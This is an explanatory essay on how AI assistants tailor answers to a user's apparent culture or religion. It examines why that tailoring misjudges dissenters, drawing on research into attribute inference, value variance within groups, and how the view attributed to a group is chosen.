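# People who dissent from their own communities, and how AI assistants avoid treating users as typical group members

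## Dissent inside communities and the cultural tailoring of AI assistants

Cultural tailoring means changing an AI assistant's answers to fit the culture, religion or country a user seems to belong to. An assistant might suggest halal restaurants to someone who has mentioned Ramadan, or tell a student in Seoul to address a professor more formally than a student in Amsterdam would. Tailoring works less well for dissenters, people who belong to a community, or seem to, but reject one or more of its norms. They include people who have left a religion, gay members of conservative congregations, and believers who want their church or mosque to change a rule.

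To tailor an answer, a system has to work out which group the user belongs to, settle on a view that the group supposedly holds, and assume the user shares it. This assumed view, used in the absence of other evidence, is the group default. It is a decent guess for members with typical opinions, but it is wrong for dissenters on the very matter they are likely to ask about, since people seldom need advice on norms they are comfortable with.

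Suppose a 26-year-old man tells an AI assistant that his sister is getting married in three weeks, and that he is gay but hasn't told anyone in his strictly religious family. He asks how to get through the wedding.

Generic advice would be to set boundaries, bring a supportive friend and consider whether this is the moment to be honest with his parents. That is sound advice for someone who can risk his parents' anger, but he can't if he lives in their house or works in his uncle's shop.

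An assistant that treated him as a typical member of his community would start from what strictly religious families believe. It would remind him how much marriage means in his faith, suggest talking to a clergyman he trusts, and perhaps treat his being gay as a struggle to overcome, all of which might suit his father very well.

An assistant answering him would use knowledge of the same community to serve his own purposes: which relatives will ask when his turn is coming, which parts of the day a brother cannot miss without causing talk, and what reply will satisfy an aunt without becoming a lie he has to keep up for years. It would take his goal of getting through the day from what he wrote, and it might ask whether anyone there knows. This answer would contain about as much cultural knowledge as one based on the group default, but would use it to describe the situation he is about to face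 rather than to fill in his values.

### Kinds of dissenter

The man at the wedding hides his disagreement, and his first need is to keep it secret. An assistant that treats disclosure as the goal misreads him about as badly as one that assumes he is a believer. Because he follows the norm in public, he looks like a typical member of the group, and only what he tells the assistant suggests otherwise.

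Someone who has left a community is in a different position. A woman who grew up as a Jehovah's Witness and is no longer religious may still seem like a member because of her home town, her vocabulary and the people she mentions. She needs an assistant that doesn't treat her as a believer, but she may still need it to know the religion well, since her parents and most of her childhood friends belong to it. Many people who leave a faith also keep parts of it, such as the food and the songs.

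Some members stay in their community but disobey one of its norms, such as a Catholic who goes to Mass every Sunday and uses contraception. She disagrees with the church about contraception but may agree with it on most other things. An assistant can fail her by reciting the church's teaching at her, or by concluding from one breach that she is leaving the church and dropping the religious content she wants. It should take her disagreement into account only on the question where she has stated it.

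A reformer stays in the community to change its norms. A woman who wants her mosque to admit women to its board needs texts, precedents, scholars who have argued her side, and the best case her opponents will make. She probably needs more knowledge of the group than any other kind of dissenter. A reply that her tradition reserves leadership for men doesn't help her, because she wants to dispute that claim.

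People move between these positions, and many occupy two at once, such as being open with friends while hiding their dissent from their parents. Labeling a user a "dissenter" would therefore help an AI assistant little more than labeling them a "believer". The assistant would still have to find out which norm the person rejects, who knows about it, and what the person wants to do.

### Why developers tailor at all

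Developers could stop tailoring, but an untailored assistant still has defaults, which come from its training text and from the people developers hire to correct its answers. Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers*, cite two 2023 papers typical of the case for tailoring. One found that chatbot answers mostly reflect American values, and the other that they reflect the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The models in those papers are several generations old. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, cite work from 2023 to 2025 with a similar conclusion, that answers on religion and morals over-represent culturally dominant groups, including Western secular identities.

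However, their own experiment casts doubt on calling the default "secular". They wrote to twenty commercial and open-source models as a lifelong member of one religion who now felt drawn to another, and gave no other information about the user. The answers tended to encourage people to join the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh religions and discourage them from leaving. They mostly did the reverse for atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. Both findings can be true, since a model may draw on secular assumptions when it explains a moral question and still answer warily when someone proposes to give up belief. Either way, users who get no tailoring still get answers shaped by someone else's culture.

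Local knowledge is also useful because people who share a value may act on it differently. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked 630 people, most of them students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to list situations in which a given value mattered and what people did in them. The behaviours they listed differed between the countries and varied a good deal within each. In a second study, with 677 participants, people could match a behaviour to its value even when only respondents from another country had thought of it. The paper also cites a finding that Turks value equality as much as other Europeans do but endorse gender equality less. So an assistant that has learned that a user cares about respect for tradition still doesn't know what he would have to do to show it, though it might learn this from knowledge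 of his community.

Vicsek and colleagues do not dispute this, but they object that calls for cultural sensitivity tend to use harmless examples, such as when to eat dinner or how much to tip, and rarely ask what more sensitivity would mean for people whom a culture marginalizes. They also repeat earlier critics' point that cultural relativism, the view that a culture's own standards settle what is right for its members, often presents a culture as something all its members agreed to and leaves out coercion and propaganda. Nearly everyone in a culture may accept its tipping customs, but rules about who may marry whom usually disadvantage some members, and an assistant that adopts such a rule as "the culture's view" sides against them. Users can face a personalization double bind, in which they must choose between an assistant whose generic answers ignore their group and one whose tailored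 answers stereotype it.

### Essentializing, and how it differs from a statistic

Psychologists have studied the habit of mind behind the stereotype. *Psychological essentialism in children* (2004) describes it as the idea that certain categories, such as "lion" or "female", have an underlying reality that nobody can observe directly, and reviews evidence that the bias appears early in life. The theory is about how people think and does not imply that the categories really have essences.

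Essentialism about social categories has two strands that need not go together. People may think of a category as natural and unchangeable, or they may think of its members as a unit with a common core, so that knowing the category tells them a great deal about each member. For religion, the common core is probably the more important strand, since few people think that membership in a denomination such as Methodism is inborn. In *Why do we essentialize*, Gelman (2003) argues that essentialism encourages and justifies stereotyping, including by sexual orientation, and makes distinctions such as caste look inevitable. Gelman traces essentialism to things that children are good at, such as searching for causes and noticing which features go together, which would help explain why it is so hard to give up.

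When applied to AI assistants, essentializing means treating group membership as if it fixed what a person believes, values or wants. This adjusts the usual meaning slightly, because we don't have to assume that a language model believes in essences. A reader can spot essentializing in an answer without knowing how the model produced it.

"Most adults in this country tell pollsters that homosexuality is never justifiable" is a statistical statement about a group. It may be correct, and it allows that the person asking may be an exception. "People in this country don't accept homosexuality" is a generic, a sentence that attributes a property to a group without giving a quantity, and a speaker can keep asserting it despite many counterexamples. "Coming from this country, you will find this difficult to accept" no longer describes the group's distribution of views and instead makes a claim about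 the user.

People naturally use generics to write about cultures, so the effect of generics on readers matters. According to Rhodes (2025), generic language contributes to essentialist beliefs about social groups from early childhood, because children take it as a sign of objective and natural differences between people. But the evidence is mixed. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, told 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented social group, using generic statements about either biological or cultural properties. The children always concluded that the properties were not accidental, but the four- and five-year-olds attributed them to upbringing, while the older children attributed them to upbringing or essence depending on the kind of property.

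That does limit the claim that generics produce essentialism, but it doesn't help a dissenter much. "He was raised to think so" attributes the group's view to him as firmly as "he was born to think so", so an assistant that reasons from upbringing can essentialize, in the sense used here, without appealing to biology.

The practical difference between a statistic and an essence shows when the person speaks up. A statistical expectation gives way once the man at the wedding says that he sees nothing wrong with being gay. If an assistant has essentialized him, the expectation survives his statement, and the answer treats him as confused, or as torn between his faith and his feelings, when he has said no such thing. (Whether even a correct guess can wrong someone is a separate, moral question.)

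### How much members of one group differ

Group membership is less stable than a field in a user profile suggests. Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which about 35 percent of American adults had a different religious affiliation from the one they grew up with. This figure is only a rough guide to dissent. Some people switch because they married, not because they disagreed with doctrine, and in countries where the law or the family punishes leaving, fewer people will leave or admit to it. The figure also misses dissenters who stay, since a Catholic who uses contraception reports the same affiliation as one who agrees with the church about everything.

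Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework, which scores people on individualism, acceptance of unequal power, "masculinity" (roughly, valuing competition over care) and discomfort with uncertainty. Only 16 to 21 percent of the variance in these values lay between countries, and the rest lay within them. On some scales, occupation accounted for more of the variance than country did. Seven broad job categories accounted for about half of the variance in acceptance of unequal power.

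If country accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variance in people's values, then guessing a user's values from the country's average instead of the world's average multiplies the typical error by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.2$, that factor is about 0.89, so knowing the user's country reduces the typical error by about 11 percent.

Even this is probably too high, because the data points in the analysis by Taras and colleagues are averages of whole study samples. Averaging cancels out most of the differences between individuals, which would otherwise add to the variation within countries. Figures for individuals are lower. Taras and colleagues note that Hofstede put country's share of the variance in his survey at 4.2 percent, and the paper on value instantiation gives a range of 2 to 12 percent for a different set of values. At those shares, the guess improves by 1 to 6 percent.

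Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached a compatible conclusion from three international data sets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. The exception was conformity values, which concern obeying rules and meeting other people's expectations. They considered only these good candidates for a shared national culture. This exception is awkward for the subject of dissent because dissenters very often struggle with the expectation to conform.

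A similar exception turns up in work on how far groups overlap. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared 86,272 respondents to the World Values Survey on 22 measures of values, trust and moral attitudes. For two bell-shaped distributions whose averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart, the overlap is $2\Phi(-d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Groups half a standard deviation apart, a gap that psychologists call medium, still share 80 percent of their responses. Pairs of countries overlapped by 84 percent on average. Pairs of religious denominations overlapped by 91 percent, and on none of the 22 measures did their average overlap fall below 84 percent. (The denominations are broad. "Muslim" pools 21,230 people from many countries, and Muslims in one town would surely differ less.)

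On sexual morality, however, the overlap between two countries fell as low as 6 percent. The survey asked people how justifiable they found abortion, homosexuality and similar issues, on a scale from 1 to 10. The median score was 1.14 in Pakistan and 7.14 in the Netherlands and Sweden. Defending dissenters by saying that groups hardly differ therefore fails on these questions, which matter most to many dissenters. An assumption about homosexuality based on group membership would be accurate for most of the Pakistani respondents.

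It would not be accurate for all of them. The Pakistani mean, 1.63, is well above the median, as one would expect if a minority gave much more permissive answers than the rest. Some people who disagreed may also have hidden it from the interviewer. The people who bring such a question to an assistant are also not a random sample of the country. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of a community reject a norm and are ten times as likely as other members to ask an assistant about it. Dissenters would then make up about a third of the people asking, and a default that fits 95 percent of the community would be wrong for them.

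## How systems infer religion, sexuality and other group membership from what users write

An assistant has to identify a user's group before it can make assumptions based on it. Some users say which group they belong to. For the rest, the system has to infer it from the conversation, the name on the account and any notes it kept from earlier chats. Most of this evidence concerns where people come from, which is a poor guide to what a dissenter believes.

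### Where the label comes from

A system learns a user's religion or sexuality most simply when the user states it, as in "I'm Catholic" or "I'm gay". Only by telling the system can dissenters describe their position precisely, for example "I grew up Catholic but stopped believing at university". Users also reveal this information in passing, as when a man asks for help with an anniversary card for his husband.

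Language is another clue. Writing in Urdu or Polish narrows down a user's likely religions a good deal, even if they mention none. Dialect can do the same within one language. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which language models adapted their answers to a user's dialect or first name, although the user had stated nothing about their background.

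Religious phrases are not reliable evidence of a speaker's religion, since plenty of atheists say "God bless you" or "inshallah" because everyone around them does. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), a study of software that grades call-centre staff, used such phrases to signal religion. The researchers had a model insert lines such as "God bless you for waiting so kindly."

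Systems also infer religion from names. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how four models assigned a religion to people when the prompt only hinted at ethnicity or age. They mostly chose "Christian" or "unaffiliated", but they linked Black names with Islam and Asian people with Buddhism more often than they did other groups, and they made older generations Christian more often than younger ones. A name is an especially bad clue to dissent, since a woman who left Islam at 19 usually still has the name her parents gave her.

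A user's phone, internet connection or writing can reveal their country. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a writer who complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 deduced that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. If nearly everyone in a country has the same religion, a system can easily infer a user's religion from their country, but the inference will be wrong for users from religious minorities.

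Stored memory can carry a label from one conversation into later ones. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users, nearly all in Europe and the United States. They found no request from the user to remember anything in 96 percent of cases. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information such as religion unless the user asks. Even so, 7 percent of the entries held data in categories that European law specially protects, which include religion and sexual orientation, and 54 percent of the participants had such data stored. Most of it concerned health. The percentages are rough because GPT-4o sorted the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74 percent of the time.

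Suppose a woman asks for Ramadan recipes because her mother is coming to stay, and the system saves a note that she is Muslim. She can delete the note only if she knows it exists. Until she deletes it, it may affect answers about dating, alcohol or her daughter's schooling.

Ordinary text also contains indirect cues. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, show how a man who worries about fitting into a small sports car reveals something about his height. Single cues like this are often weak, so a profile combines many of them, such as the weekday someone never works, what they don't drink, and whom they visit at the holidays.

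### From text to attribute

Attribute inference means estimating a characteristic that a person has not stated from what they write. In the formal version that Staab and colleagues introduced, a model receives a text $t$ by a user $u$ and returns pairs of attributes and values. Later systems add a confidence score, so that the output is

$$f(t) = \{(a_1, \hat v_1, c_1), \dots, (a_k, \hat v_k, c_k)\}$$

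where $a_j$ is an attribute such as age, $\hat v_j$ is the predicted value and $c_j$ is the confidence. A prediction is correct if $\hat v_j$ matches the user's true value. The model need not have seen anything about the person during training. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, separate attribute inference from memorization on these grounds, because the model derives the attribute from the text in front of it.

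A system can also leave an attribute blank, and often it should. *DAIQ* (2025) tests models on questions that contain no demographic information. Although the prompt asks for a guess about the writer, any guess is an error.

Ignoring guesses below some confidence score is only a limited safeguard. The system that Du and colleagues built rates its own inferences from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of them by hand, and every inference with a score of 4 or 5 passed. But 98 percent of all inferences had a score of 4 or 5, so the scale does little to distinguish between them. The users were pseudonymous, so the researchers could judge whether an inference was reasonable given the posts, but not whether it was true of the person.

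### How accurate the guesses are

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016, and labeled eight attributes of the users wherever they felt fairly certain. They then gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4, the most accurate, matched the human label on its first guess 85.5 percent of the time and within three guesses 95.2 percent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. After software removed place names and other direct references, GPT-4 still got the location right in about 55 percent of cases, down from 86, partly because regional slang remained.

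In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) drew 240 profiles from an American health survey. One model played each person in a chat about their troubles and was told to treat personal details as private, while another played the chatbot. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and guessed 21 of the person's attributes.

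Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, focused more on why a system makes a particular guess. Their system extracts people, places, jobs and the relations between them from a user's posts, one post at a time, and links each item to its source post. It joins these items into a graph and summarizes the clusters. For each attribute, it retrieves the relevant part of the graph and prompts a model for a value, a confidence score and supporting records. It was right 86.7 percent of the time on a synthetic benchmark and 84.6 percent on real Reddit histories. The direct method of Staab and colleagues scored higher on both (88.7 and 92.1 percent), although it failed on a few users whose histories were too long.

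The table gives the percentage of correct first guesses. The number in brackets in the last column is the number of chats in which the model guessed. A dash marks an attribute the researchers did not test.

| Attribute | Staab and colleagues, Reddit comments | Khan and colleagues, Reddit histories | Wang and colleagues, simulated chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98 | 89 | 100 (61) |
| Place of birth | 93 | – | – |
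| Relationship status | 92 | – | 94 (107) |
| Location | 86 | – | 100 (1) |
| Age | 78 | 81 | 87 (113) |
| Occupation | 72 | – | 65 (108) |
| Education | 68 | – | 58 (67) |
| Income | 63 | – | 38 (8) |
| Sexual orientation | – | – | 93 (43) |
| Religion | – | – | – |

As the table's last row shows, none of these three teams tested religion. Staab and colleagues based their eight categories on American census data, which doesn't cover religion. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) presents the synthetic benchmark that Khan and colleagues used, and it keeps the same eight categories. Claims that language models can detect a user's faith with 85 percent accuracy therefore use a figure from studies of attributes such as age, place and job.

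The only accuracy figure for sexual orientation comes from 43 simulated chats, in which the model was right 40 times. This is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 43 simulated users were gay. If 40 were straight, a program that always answered "straight" would have been right just as often. A language model playing a gay character may also drop more recognizable hints than a gay person would. But the simulated users revealed their orientation less often than real people did. When Wang and colleagues ran the same inference on transcripts of real counselling sessions, the model found enough to guess at sexual orientation in 32 percent of them, compared with 18 percent of the simulated chats.

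Much simpler programs can pick up some of these signals. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted more than a million Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained logistic regressions and decision trees on them. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a classifier finds most of the real cases with few false alarms. Compared with always guessing the most common answer, the classifiers raised F1 by about 0.25 each for being female and being American, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for personality types. These averages are inflated because the researchers had first searched for promising combinations of forum and trait. They did not test religion or sexual orientation.

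In their results, forums on feminism did not make gender easy to predict, and a forum devoted to one personality type was a poor source for predicting personality. Forums about personal finance worked well for prediction, apparently because people there describe their lives. So users can't avoid being labelled just by avoiding the subject.

### Accurate by whose standard

All these percentages depend on what the researchers took as the truth, and for dissenters this matters more than the choice of model. Staab and colleagues had only the comments, the names of the forums and a search engine. If religion were evaluated the same way, and a user had left his church but wrote like a member, the human readers would make the same mistake as the model, and the model's answer would be counted as correct.

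Synthetic data has a related problem. Yukhymenko and colleagues instructed the models playing their 300 invented users to write comments that strongly reflect their profiles without stating the attributes outright. This makes sense for a benchmark that needs something to infer, but it also fills the benchmark with people who write as their profiles would suggest, which dissenters don't do on at least one subject.

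Self-reported labels are better, such as those that users had attached to their own accounts in the Reddit histories Khan and colleagues used. For religion, researchers would want at least two such labels, one for the community a person comes from and one for what they now believe. The interesting test cases would be people whose two labels differ.

### The picture inside the model

An assistant can end up labeling a user without running a profiling program. To study what happens inside a model during an ordinary chat, Neplenbroek and colleagues generated 14,000 conversations from templates in which a user asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and personality traits. In some conversations, the user first states an age, gender, race or social class, while in others the user states none of these. The user also mentions things that are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of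 some group, such as miso soup.

To measure how the model represented the user, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They trained the probes on plain introductions in which users did or did not state their group. So if a probe returns "Asian" after six rounds about food and hobbies, the model's internal state resembles its state after a user says they are Asian.

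In chats with stereotypically Asian content and no stated race, the probe returned "Asian" for 98.8 percent of conversations with Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, compared with 7.4 percent when the content was neutral. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. Users would have had trouble noticing this, because when the researchers had them ask "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of answers. But when the user asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

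The conversations closest to a dissenter's situation are those in which the user states one identity and then talks about things that suggest another. All three models kept some trace of the stated identity, and stereotypes had less effect than when the user stated none, but in several cases the stereotype still outweighed the statement. When users told Gemma that they were white or non-binary and the later content suggested another group, the probe returned the stereotyped group more often than the stated one (56 to 74 percent of the time, against 24 to 39 percent). The same happened whenever the later content was stereotypically Asian or Hispanic. Llama was steadier, but it too represented the user as the wrong gender in up to 39 percent of conversations. Gemma's answers also changed, with mentions of the stereotyped gender rising by 8 to 26 percentage points in replies to questions where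 gender was relevant but the user had not asked about it directly.

Pushing the models' activations towards the stated group largely repaired this. The technique failed for users who had not stated a group, because pushing the activations towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group more often in their answers.

These numbers may not apply to today's large assistants, because the models tested had seven to nine billion parameters and are a few generations old. The experiment also did not cover religion or sexual orientation, but a similar effect is easy to imagine. For example, a user might say he is an atheist, then over the next half hour ask for a reading for his grandmother's funeral Mass, a present for a godchild's confirmation, and a polite way to get out of Easter lunch. If the cues accumulate as they did in Gemma, the assistant may end up answering him as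 if he were Catholic.

### Why dissenters are hard to label

In the miso soup case the stereotype is wrong about the user, but the cues in a dissenter's writing usually point to something true. If the former Jehovah's Witness writes "Kingdom Hall" where others would write "church", or mentions her parents' faith, a system that links her to the Witnesses is right about her background. It goes wrong if it then records "Jehovah's Witness" as her religion and assumes she holds the group's beliefs.

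More text or a better model may not fix this. Let $B$ mean that a member of group $G$ holds the group's norm, and $\neg B$ that the member rejects it. After reading the text $t$, the odds that the member holds the norm are

$$\frac{P(B \mid t, G)}{P(\neg B \mid t, G)} = \frac{P(t \mid B, G)}{P(t \mid \neg B, G)} \times \frac{P(B \mid G)}{P(\neg B \mid G)}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how likely a believer and a dissenter are to write such a text. If both would describe a family dinner in the same words, the fraction equals 1, and the odds that the writer is a believer remain those of the group as a whole. A thousand messages about family dinners can therefore let a system identify a user's group with certainty without improving on the group default as an estimate of what that user believes.

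The fraction can also lead to a wrong inference. A man who hides that he is gay may write about looking for a wife because his mother has asked him to find one and he has to answer her. The woman who wants her mosque to admit women to its board probably quotes scripture and names scholars more often than most members who accept the rule, so a classifier that counts religious vocabulary would rate her as more devout than them.

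People change their minds, but the formal definition of attribute inference treats everything a person has written as one text. Khan and colleagues found that their system typically cited only about 3 percent of a user's posts to support a guess about age or sex, which is a dozen or so for someone with 450 comments. If guesses about religion work similarly, a system could label someone a member of a religion based on a dozen comments they wrote before leaving it.

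### What a label is worth

Suppose a developer runs a fairly good classifier for sexual orientation on 10,000 people, of whom 500 (5 percent) are gay. It correctly flags 400 of them (80 percent), but also wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 others (10 percent). Of the 1,350 people it flags, only about 30 percent are gay.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the population has the attribute, and the classifier finds a share $s$ of those who have it and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those who don't, then the share of flagged people who have it is

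$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

A classifier's guesses are less reliable when the attribute is rarer. If 2 percent of people had the attribute instead of 5 percent, the same classifier would be right about 14 percent of the people it flags. At 5 percent, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 200 straight people to be right about 90 percent of those it flags.

These problems don't show up in overall accuracy. The classifier in the example is right about 8,950 of 10,000 people, or 89.5 percent. That would look respectable in the table above, but it is lower than the 95 percent accuracy of labelling everyone straight.

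The 100 gay people whom the classifier misses are unlikely to be a random fifth. Those who mention a boyfriend or a Pride march are easy to find, so it will tend to miss those who have kept quiet, and an assistant that accepts the result will treat them as straight. The 950 people it wrongly labels gay are also at risk in places where suspicion alone can get someone hurt.

Religion poses a different problem, because in many places the group is large and the label will usually be correct. Suppose a system labels 100 users as members of a faith, and 90 of them are. Suppose also that 80 percent of members and 30 percent of other people believe that members should marry within the faith. Then 72 of the 90 members and 3 of the 10 non-members hold that belief, so a system that assumed all 100 users held it would be wrong about 25 of them.

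Of the 25 exceptions, only 7 are people the system put in the wrong group, and the other 18 are members who disagree. A classifier that never mislabelled anyone would reduce wrong assumptions from 25 in 100 to 20.

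## Whose opinion becomes the view attributed to a group

Even if a system always identified a user's group correctly, it would still have to determine what that group thinks. It could rely on official doctrine, a survey of members, a dataset compiled by researchers, or what people have written about the group online. When these sources disagree, the choice between them determines which members count as exceptions. Language models are trained on all four kinds of material, so one source often prevails without anyone having chosen it.

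### Official doctrine and the survey majority

The Catholic Church objects to contraception, such as condoms, the pill and sterilization, though it lets married couples space births by abstaining on fertile days. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,787 American Catholics, in which 84 percent said the church should allow Catholics to use birth control. The figure was 72 percent among those who attend Mass weekly and 90 percent among the rest.

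Suppose a Catholic woman asks an AI assistant how to put off having another child for two years. If the assistant took Catholics' view from doctrine, it would explain how to track fertile days, and might leave out the pill or present it as a matter for her conscience. If it took their view from the survey, it would list the usual methods and might treat the church's teaching as a formality, which would not help a woman who follows it. The table gives the percentage of American Catholics for whom each assumption would be wrong.

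| Source of the group default | Assumed view | All Catholics | Weekly Mass-goers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official doctrine | The church should not allow birth control | 84 | 72 | 90 |
| Survey majority | The church should allow it | 16 | 28 | 10 |

(The second row slightly overstates the errors, because it counts people who gave no answer as disagreeing.)

A Catholic who goes to Mass every Sunday and uses contraception probably agrees with most of the people at her church. In the survey, Catholics who accept the teaching against contraception are the minority. Assuming that Catholics hold the majority view instead of the doctrinal one would prevent about four in five of the wrong assumptions, and the remaining ones would be about those who accept the teaching.

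The question's wording makes the 84 percent less certain than it looks. As Pew Research Center acknowledges, the phrase "use birth control" doesn't separate the methods the church accepts from those it rejects, so someone who approves only of tracking fertile days could have said yes. The question was also about what the church should allow, and a person can want a rule relaxed for others while still following it.

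Doctrine leaves out the views of members who have no part in making it. The Catholic Church does not ordain women, and 51 percent of the respondents said women have too little influence in it.

A survey also leaves people out, starting with how it defines a member. Pew Research Center (2025) counted as Catholic any adult who said they were. About 13 percent of them pray daily, attend Mass weekly and go to confession every year, and another 13 percent seldom or never do any of the three. According to Religion News Service's *New Pew report reveals challenges for Catholic evangelization* (2025), 20 percent of American adults identify as Catholic by religion and 9 percent are former Catholics. The average excludes those who disagreed so strongly that they left, which makes the remaining members look more content. Catholic Review noted that the February survey also reached too few Black or Asian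 Catholics to report their answers separately.

On some questions, the majority view depends on who counts as a member. Most American Catholics (59 percent) want the church to ordain women as priests, but 56 percent of weekly Mass-goers do not. Opinion also varies by country. Pew Research Center (2024) found that support for allowing birth control ranged from 63 percent of Catholics in Brazil to 86 percent in Argentina. About two thirds of Catholics in Chile thought priests should be able to marry, while most in neighbouring Peru thought they should not.

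A default that combines several majority views fits fewer people than any one of them. In the 2025 survey, most American Catholics wanted the church to allow birth control (84 percent), in vitro fertilization (83), women deacons (68), married priests (63) and women priests (59). At most 59 percent can hold all five views, and if the answers were unrelated, only 18 percent would. The answers are surely correlated to some degree, so the true figure is probably between the two, and American Catholics who hold all five "typical" views may well be a minority.

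### When the authorities disagree

Some religions have several official answers to the same question. Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and they differ on questions such as whether to hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The founders of the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools considered this prayer prescribed, based on two reports about Muhammad. The founders of the other two held that it was reserved for Muhammad. An assistant that begins its answer to such a question with "Islam teaches" will either present one side's position as that of the whole religion or get the facts wrong.

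In *Sacred or Synthetic*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models know these differences. They took rulings on worship, charity, marriage and divorce from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turn them into 120 questions, each with one answer per school. Native Arabic speakers checked the questions and answers. The researchers then asked six models the questions in Arabic and English, naming the school each time.

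In English, GPT-4o's answers to questions about the Hanafi school were fully correct 56 percent of the time and completely wrong 10 percent of the time. For the Maliki school, the figures were 37 and 23 percent. The researchers suspect that the web has more Hanafi material. In Arabic, the language of the encyclopedia, GPT-4o's average over the four schools was 28 percent, compared with 46 percent in English. All six models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

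Every prompt named a school, so the experiment does not show which school's rulings a model gives when the user names none. If it defaults to the school it answers most accurately about, a Maliki user would often get Hanafi rulings presented as the Muslim position. Guessing the school from the user's country would correct this for many people, but a Muslim who finds her own school's ruling hard to live with may most need to hear that another school rules differently. An answer that set out all four schools' positions would tell her this, but the study's scoring did not favour such answers, because a reply with relevant extra information could count as only partly correct.

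The encyclopedia records the established positions of four Sunni schools, so it leaves out Shia law. The dataset also leaves out fatwas, the opinions that scholars give on particular people's circumstances. A model can't learn from either source how closely ordinary Muslims follow the rulings, and a table with one column per school leaves out reformist readings that no school has adopted. The compilers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries where they noticed mistakes, so errors about the other three schools were more likely to remain.

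### What annotators can choose from

Developers also learn what groups want by paying people, called annotators, to pick the best of several answers to a prompt. This lets ordinary members speak for themselves, which seems to avoid the problem with encyclopedias, though they can choose only among the answers offered.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examined both what people want and what models offer them. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers supplied three of the answers, edited so that two leaned towards opposite poles of a value dimension and the third was balanced. The main dimensions were traditional and religious versus secular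 values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression. In reply to "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, one answer might mention the support of the person's faith and another the time that healing takes.

In all five countries, the typical participant's choices averaged near the balanced answers, but substantial numbers of people leaned clearly towards each combination of poles. Some of this spread is noise, because a participant's score on each dimension rested on only about seven choices. People's taste in answers can also differ from their beliefs, since an unbeliever might find religious condolences comforting. Even so, giving Indians religious answers and French people secular ones by default would displease many people in both countries.

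The 21 models in the study varied much less. In English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression, a range that matched only 41 percent of the participants' scores. When the researchers drew four answers from a model, as developers commonly do for annotators, the set included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time on average. A religious annotator who never sees a traditional answer cannot choose one, and the resulting data will look as if nobody wants one. Asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60 percent.

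The researchers used this method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so others can study how much people disagree about the same answers. The dataset includes far fewer people than the survey, and its annotators came from a data-labelling company. Each country also contains many communities, so a conservative congregation in Brazil, for example, could have few annotators or none, and its dissenters would be even less likely to be included.

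### What outsiders write about a group

Most text does not identify its writer. When a label such as "blind person" or "Asian woman" does appear, the writer may well be an outsider describing such a person. A model that learns what usually follows the label may therefore learn how outsiders see the group.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers also told four models to answer as a person with each identity, and gathered 100 answers per question. The questions included what it is like to be such a person in American society, what the person thinks about political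 issues such as immigration, and whether a message is offensive.

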